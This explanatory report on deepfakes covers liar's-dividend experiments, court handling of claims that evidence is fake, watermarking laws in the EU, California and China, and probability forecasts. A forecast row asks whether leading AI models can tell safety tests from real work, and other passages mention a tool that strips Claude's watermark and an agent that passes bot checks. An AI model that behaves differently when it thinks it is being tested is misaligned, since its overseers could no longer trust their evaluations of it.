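Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling real scandals fake. They ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which a former politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then saw an invented statement in which the politician called the story fake and either pointed to how much misinformation there is or blamed opponents.

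When participants had read about the scandal, these claims raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with silence. In the first experiment, about 44% of participants opposed a politician who said nothing, and 32% to 34% opposed one who claimed the story was fake. In a later experiment, belief that the politician had made the remark fell from 44% to about 35%. The false claims did slightly better than an apology (0.10 standard deviations), but not clearly better than a plain denial. Some of the gain may therefore come simply from denying the story, which politicians could do long before deepfakes.

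Video was harder to dismiss. In three of four comparisons, the false claim brought no reliable gain. In the fourth, from November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. By then, only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in the first experiment, but the study also took place just after an election, which may have made people more partisan.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find an effect for video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, genuine footage of one of two American politicians slurring their words. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake.

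| Average rating from 1 to 7 | After an apology | After a deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, first politician | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Leadership ability, second politician | 3.01 | 4.07 |
| Belief that the video was manipulated, first politician | 4.09 | 5.21 |
| Belief that the video was manipulated, second politician | 3.32 | 4.12 |

These differences are large, but part of the gap probably reflects the harm of apologizing, which confirms the scandal. The study's own analysis supports this, since only 0.20 of the average 1.22-point gain in leadership ratings came through a stronger belief that the video was manipulated.

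False accusations from third parties can also make an authentic video less credible. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) showed participants an authentic political speech and a false fact-check of it, and 788 people completed both rounds. The fact-check made the speech less credible, and the effect lasted three days, but it didn't change views on the policy discussed. Participants found a claim that the video was a deepfake less believable than a milder claim that it contained errors.

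All three studies predate the most realistic video generators, so a false denial may work better now. Fact-checking can reduce the danger. In another experiment by Schiff and colleagues, it eliminated the politician's gain.

A bare denial is weak evidence, because guilty people make it too. Suppose 95% of people shown in fakes deny them and 80% of people shown in genuine recordings deny those. A denial then multiplies the odds that a recording is fake by only about 1.2. Specific evidence, such as proof that the person was in another city at the time, can change the odds far more.

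Courts are starting to make this distinction. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarizes guidance that judges should neither accept a claim that evidence is fake just because the technology exists nor dismiss it without consideration. In a 2025 case cited in the guidance, an Ontario court rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage was manipulated.

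Dashti proposes a similar approach for the International Criminal Court. The party offering a recording would first show where it came from. A party that wants closer scrutiny would then have to give a concrete reason to doubt it, and the judges would decide how much checking that reason justifies. The threshold has to be low, because raising a doubt takes one sentence while answering it may take original devices, platform records and expert witnesses, which a poorly funded defense may be unable to get. It also must not require the accused to prove the recording is fake, since the prosecution has to prove guilt.

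### Where these checks fail

An insider can defeat a check that would stop any outsider. An employee who is part of the fraud can falsely say that the executive confirmed the payment. Requiring two approvals forces the fraudster to recruit or deceive two people, but the second approval adds less protection if one approver reports to the other.

Attackers can also look for easier targets. Suppose 100 companies each receive ten fake calls a year, and 80% of the 1,000 calls succeed. If half of the companies adopt call-backs with a 1.6% failure rate and attackers keep calling every company equally, the number of successful frauds falls from 800 to 408. If attackers switch entirely to the other 50 companies, it stays at 800. Call-backs would still be worthwhile for each company that adopted them, but the total would fall only once unprotected targets became scarce.

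Some people don't have the second channel that a check requires. A bank can't call back a customer who has no stable phone number, and a witness in a war zone may risk their life by speaking to a reporter. Organizations may respond by collecting more records about everyone. Location histories and security cameras can confirm that a recording is genuine or support an alibi, but they also let governments and employers track people. Anyone who avoids them would find it harder to prove where they were.

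Contextual checks sometimes can't establish whether a video is real. Suppose an anonymous sender gives a newspaper a video of a soldier shooting a prisoner in an empty field, with no other witnesses and no signed record in the file. The editor can ask whether the soldier's unit was nearby and whether a prisoner is missing, but a forger may have built the story around a real unit and a real disappearance. Studying the picture won't settle the matter either if generators can make an equally convincing video. The video may still be some evidence, since few people would fabricate a killing, but its strength then depends on who had a reason to fake it.

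## What do laws now rely on, and what should policymakers expect?

Most new laws on synthetic media rely on AI companies to mark their own output. Making fakes more realistic doesn't defeat these marks, but people who want to deceive can choose a generator that doesn't add them. Rules that make a bank or platform responsible for a loss can work regardless of how the fake was made.

| What the rule relies on | Example | If passive detection fails | If some generators stay unmarked |
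|---|---|---|---|
| Passive detection | Chinese platforms must label uploads that show traces of AI | The rule fails too | It still helps while detectors work |
| Marks from cooperating companies | EU and Californian duties on AI developers | People can still identify marked content | It misses everything those generators make |
| Signed records | California's rules for platforms and, from 2028, cameras | Genuine files with records can still show their origin | The same, but files without records remain uncertain |
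| Procedure and liability | The US removal rule for intimate images, British bank refunds | It still works | It still works |

### The EU's marking duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. The current text (European Commission, *Article 50*) requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Deployers, who use AI systems professionally, must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text published on matters of public interest.

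Providers of systems already on the market had until December 2 to start marking their output, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Source code and standard editing, such as spell-checking, are exempt. Private use is also exempt, so someone who makes a deepfake as a hobby and posts it on social media doesn't have to label it. A gang that regularly earns money from cloned voices arguably does have to label them, but fraudsters won't disclose that a voice is fake.

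Under the EU AI Act, AI text needs no label if a person has reviewed its substance and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Many of the AI-written newspaper articles researchers have found may therefore be lawful without a label. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) notes that publishers who follow the EU's Code of Practice don't have to record each review, so a regulator may struggle to prove that an article wasn't reviewed.

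The Code is voluntary, and about 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Signatories can use it to show that they comply, while others must convince regulators that their own methods are adequate. Most files need both a signed record and a hidden watermark. Plain text in a chat can't carry a record, so it needs only the watermark, and text under 200 tokens needs neither. Signatories must also forbid their users from deliberately removing the records, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media.

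Companies must offer free detectors for their marks, but Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that they may limit text detectors to verified experts for now because text detectors are less reliable. By February 2, 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together, so that nobody has to try each company's in turn. However, checking a text with many detectors can increase the chance of a false match. If 50 detectors each wrongly flag 0.1% of human texts, and their errors are unrelated, about 4.9% of human texts will get at least one false match.

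The law requires marks to be robust only "as far as this is technically feasible". A developer, Guillaume Meyer, has already released a tool meant to remove the watermark from Claude's text. Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, argues that the tool doesn't put Anthropic in breach and that most people won't bother with such tools. Both points seem right, but the feasibility clause also means that the duty can weaken as AI improves. If better paraphrasing models made every text watermark fragile, a company could comply fully with a mark that rarely survives paraphrasing.

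The limits of the exemptions are also unclear. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) are meant to clarify them, but according to Orrick's summary, converting a photograph to black and white counts as standard editing under one exemption and as too large a change under another.

An EU rule can reach well beyond Europe when companies cooperate. Anthropic marks Claude's output worldwide, which the law doesn't require. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* suggests that this is because running one system everywhere is cheaper than running two.

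### California's marks, records and cameras

California's law covers images, video and audio but not text. It previously applied only to generators with more than a million monthly users, but SB 1000, an amendment that took effect on September 30, 2026, extends it to every generator that the public in California can use. Each developer must hide a disclosure in its output that identifies the company, the system and the time, and indicates whether AI created or altered the content (text published by CalMatters, 2026). The amendment also ended an exemption for television, streaming and film services, leaving only the one for video games, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

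The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A violation that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million, which is little for a large AI company but could ruin a small one.

SB 1000 also changed the name of the free tool that developers must offer from "AI detection tool" to "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate, because the software only has to recognize its own company's output. *SB 1000* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier draft, quotes a supporter who described a shift "from passive detection to active and embedded disclosure".

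According to the same analysis, the bill's author argued that visible labels lead people to assume that anything unlabeled is authentic, and the final law no longer requires developers to offer them. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that visible labels are the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from. The author's worry is justified as long as many fakes carry no mark, but a hidden mark helps only people whose software or platform displays it.

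A mark can also discredit genuine evidence. The analysis describes how someone could run a real video through a generator that only adds a watermark, then post the result as proof that the event never happened. Marks can also mislabel a person's own speech, because people who can't speak may use an AI voice every day, as Disability Rights California pointed out. Lawmakers exempted such assistive systems until 2029, with a $50,000 penalty per violation for companies that falsely claim the exemption.

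More duties follow under the California Business and Professions Code's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), as amended in 2025:

- From January 1, 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must look for standard provenance records, display them and not knowingly remove them.
- From the same day, websites that host downloadable AI models must not knowingly offer one that doesn't add the required disclosures.
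- From January 1, 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders must offer records and turn them on by default, as far as this is feasible.

The platform rule addresses one of the main reasons records rarely reach viewers. The rule for model hosts is the most direct attempt in any of these laws to deal with unmarked generators, but people can keep the copies they already have or download models from a site that ignores California law. The state has also banned deleting digital watermarks, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

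Regulators could easily overestimate how well marking works. Suppose people post a million AI images, 10,000 of them meant to deceive, and 95% of the harmless images carry a mark but only 20% of the deceptive ones do. Then 94% of all AI images are marked, which looks like excellent compliance, but 8,000 of the 10,000 deceptive images are unmarked.

### Labels in China and removal in the United States

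China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 1, 2025, combine marks with passive detection. Companies that offer generators must put hidden labels in the files those generators produce, and visible ones on content that could mislead the public. Platforms then classify an upload with a hidden label as AI-generated, and one that only the uploader declares to be AI as possibly AI-generated. If a platform finds no hidden label or declaration but detects other traces of AI, it must label the file as suspected AI-generated content.

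Only the last group can include output from unmarked generators, and it depends on detectors. With a false positive rate of 1%, a platform that receives 10 million genuine uploads a day would wrongly label 100,000 of them. Users can also ask a company to leave out the visible label if they accept responsibility for adding it, but the company must then keep a log for at least six months. The measures set no fines of their own, so regulators have to punish violations under other laws.

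The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The victim doesn't have to prove that a picture is fake, so better generators don't weaken the rule. Similarly, a British bank customer's right to a refund after fraud doesn't depend on whether the fraudster's voice was cloned.

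Legislators can also ban a deception without providing a way to check for it. California now requires public comments at local government meetings to come from real people, but a clerk reading a written comment cannot reliably tell whether a person sent it.

### How earlier predictions turned out

In 2018, several researchers bet on whether, by the end of that year, a deepfake of a political candidate would get more than two million views before anyone debunked it, and none did. In September 2019, Hao Li, a deepfake pioneer, told CNBC that "perfectly real" fakes would be available to ordinary people in six months to a year, a prediction that was years too early.

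The most repeated forecast, that as much as 90% of online content might be synthetic by 2026, comes from *Facing Reality?* (2022), a report by Europol, the EU's police agency. The report cites a 2020 book by Nina Schick. The number seems to have started as an estimate about video alone by the head of Synthesia, a company that sells synthetic video. The forecast now looks far too high, since even the industry estimate for new English web articles is that only about half are synthetic.

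In February 2025, the British government projected that people would share 8 million deepfakes that year, up from 500,000 in 2023. The 2023 figure was itself a forecast by DeepMedia, a company that sells deepfake detection. The increase is exactly four doublings in two years, which suggests that the projection was an extrapolation. Nobody has counted the real total, so the projection can't be checked against it.

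The research company Gartner predicted in February 2024 that by 2026, 30% of enterprises would consider face-based identity checks unreliable on their own because of deepfakes. These checks do have weaknesses, but only a survey of companies could show whether 30% have reached that conclusion.

In May 2024, Deloitte forecast that generative AI could raise US fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, from $12.3 billion in 2023. The forecast seems to cover more than deepfakes, although people often quote it as a deepfake figure, because its starting point is close to the FBI's total for all reported internet crime in 2023. The FBI's total rose to $16.6 billion in 2024, about as fast as Deloitte expected. The FBI's figure for AI-related crime in 2025 was only $893 million, but many victims may not know that AI was involved.

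Edwards predicts that platforms will start to filter content by its watermarks, calling this a matter of "when, not if". No major platform had done so by early 2026, according to a British parliamentary briefing that Edwards cites. The prediction has no date, so it can't be proven wrong, but the concern behind it is reasonable because a platform that hides marked content would punish honest users and miss everyone who avoided the mark.

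### Forecasts for one, three and ten years

The probabilities below are judgments based on the evidence in earlier sections and on the assumptions that developers keep retraining their detectors and that attackers can choose their tools.

| Statement | End of 2027 | End of 2029 | End of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text detector catches 90% of long, unedited chatbot prose at 1% false positives | 90% | 70% | 35% |
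| It catches at least half of the texts by people who use the best cheap way to evade it | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| A detector catches half of the fakes in a new collection of suspicious online videos, at 1% false positives | 45% | 40% | 20% |
| A detector has an equal error rate below 5% on phone calls made with that year's voice clones | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Puzzles and behavior checks stop most AI agents built to look human | 10% | 5% | 3% |
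| Leading AI models can't tell safety tests from real work | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Someone forges a signature under the ML-DSA standard without stealing or misusing a key | 1% | 4% | 15% |
| Calls to a known number, where staff make them, stop 90% of impersonation by outsiders | 95% | 95% | 90% |

The forecast for text depends heavily on whether chatbots keep the style that detectors recognize. Companies have little reason to remove that style to help cheaters, but many customers dislike it. If a leading company trains its chatbots to write much more like people, the 70% estimate for 2029 should fall to about 40%; otherwise it should be about 85%. People who try to evade detection can already use base models and humanizers, so their chances of success depend less on what the companies do.

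**Images and video.** One updated detector caught only 24% of the fakes in a 2024 collection of suspicious videos when set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine videos. Retraining should improve this, particularly for clips that are entirely fake. If forgers mostly alter small parts of genuine footage, there is perhaps a 20% chance that detectors will catch half of the fakes by 2029.

Retraining has worked well on clean voice recordings, but phone calls carry less evidence, and new cloning systems appear faster than banks replace their software. The forecast for 2029 would rise to about 35% if most calls carried a wider range of frequencies.

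One agent built to look human already gets past most bot checks on live websites, and harder tests would also turn away real users. If large sites adopt personhood credentials, they should still be able to limit the number of accounts per person in 2036.

The slow rise in the table assumes that more companies will test agents on copies of real work. If they don't, 5% is a better estimate for all three dates.

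AI has sped up the search for mathematical weaknesses in digital signature schemes, so a 15% chance of finding one over ten years isn't negligible, but users can switch to another scheme if they prepare. Call-backs to known numbers depend on phone companies and staff, not on how realistic cloned voices become.

### What should change these forecasts

| Indicator | Latest evidence | Result that should change the forecasts |
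|---|---|---|
| True positive rate of a detector left unchanged for 6 and 12 months | 92% for images and 80% for videos made more than two months after one detector's release | A fall of more than 20 percentage points in 6 months |
| Error that remains after retraining | 1.7% for one speech detector | Above 10% in several serious attempts |
| Detection of base-model text | One detector attributed 24% of an agent's text to AI when the agent used a base model | Above 80% after retraining |
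| Lag of open-weight models | Researchers seldom measure it for fakes | Less than three months behind the best marked generators |
| Share of genuine media that reaches viewers with a valid record | Unknown, probably small | Above 90% |
| Use of personhood credentials | World's identity app is available in more than 150 countries, but the strongest proof still requires an iris scan | Large websites require them and renting one stays expensive |

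A fall in the first indicator alone would call for faster updates. A high error rate after retraining would be more serious, because faster updates might not help. If the lag for open-weight models were short, marking laws would have little effect on determined attackers, who could get nearly the same quality without a mark. If 90% of genuine pictures carried a record, a missing record would become a useful warning.

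These measurements would be cheap compared with the systems they concern. A public laboratory could freeze several detectors, test them every month on new fakes and new genuine material at a fixed false positive rate of 1%, and then retrain a copy of each. The EU's AI Office plans to review the Code of Practice at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Monthly results would show whether that review schedule is frequent enough.

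### Four ways to spend money and political effort

Detection is still worth funding because detectors are the only tool that works on files whose makers refused to cooperate, including fakes already online. Retraining often restores much of the accuracy detectors lose as generative models improve, and even a mediocre detector can help estimate how common AI content is. The main drawbacks are that the work never ends and that honest people are falsely accused when institutions trust a flag too much.

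A law requiring AI generators to mark their output can reach a large share of AI content, because a limited number of companies run the most popular generators. Few ordinary users will try to remove a mark, and Edwards expects investigators to treat evidence that someone did as a "smoking gun". The main drawback is that people may take a missing mark as proof of authenticity. Marking can also hurt honest users, such as fiction writers who fear that a watermark will ruin their reputation even if they used Claude for only part of their work.

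**Governments could build identity systems.** A credential can limit how many accounts one person opens, no matter how well an AI agent imitates people. Detectors can't provide this limit, which would help most against mass manipulation of polls, reviews and ticket sales. But people would depend on whoever issues the credentials, and those without one could lose access to services they need. Governments could reduce this harm by reserving credentials for uses where the number of distinct people matters, and by keeping an alternative such as an office visit.

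Laws can move liability from victims to banks, platforms and phone companies, which can change procedures that victims can't. If these companies pay for the losses, they have a reason to find the checks that work best, and lawmakers don't have to predict which detector or watermark will keep working. The main drawback is excessive caution. A bank may delay honest payments or close the accounts of customers it considers risky, and a platform with 48 hours to act may delete a lawful picture because that is safer than investigating the complaint.

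These options compete for budgets, but they address different harms. For payment fraud, liability is the strongest option, because the losses are measurable and call-backs are inexpensive. Liability does much less about an anonymous political video, because there may be no company to hold liable, and punishing platforms for every mistake would encourage them to remove real footage. For such videos, public money is better spent on signed records and on reporters who can find witnesses than on another label.
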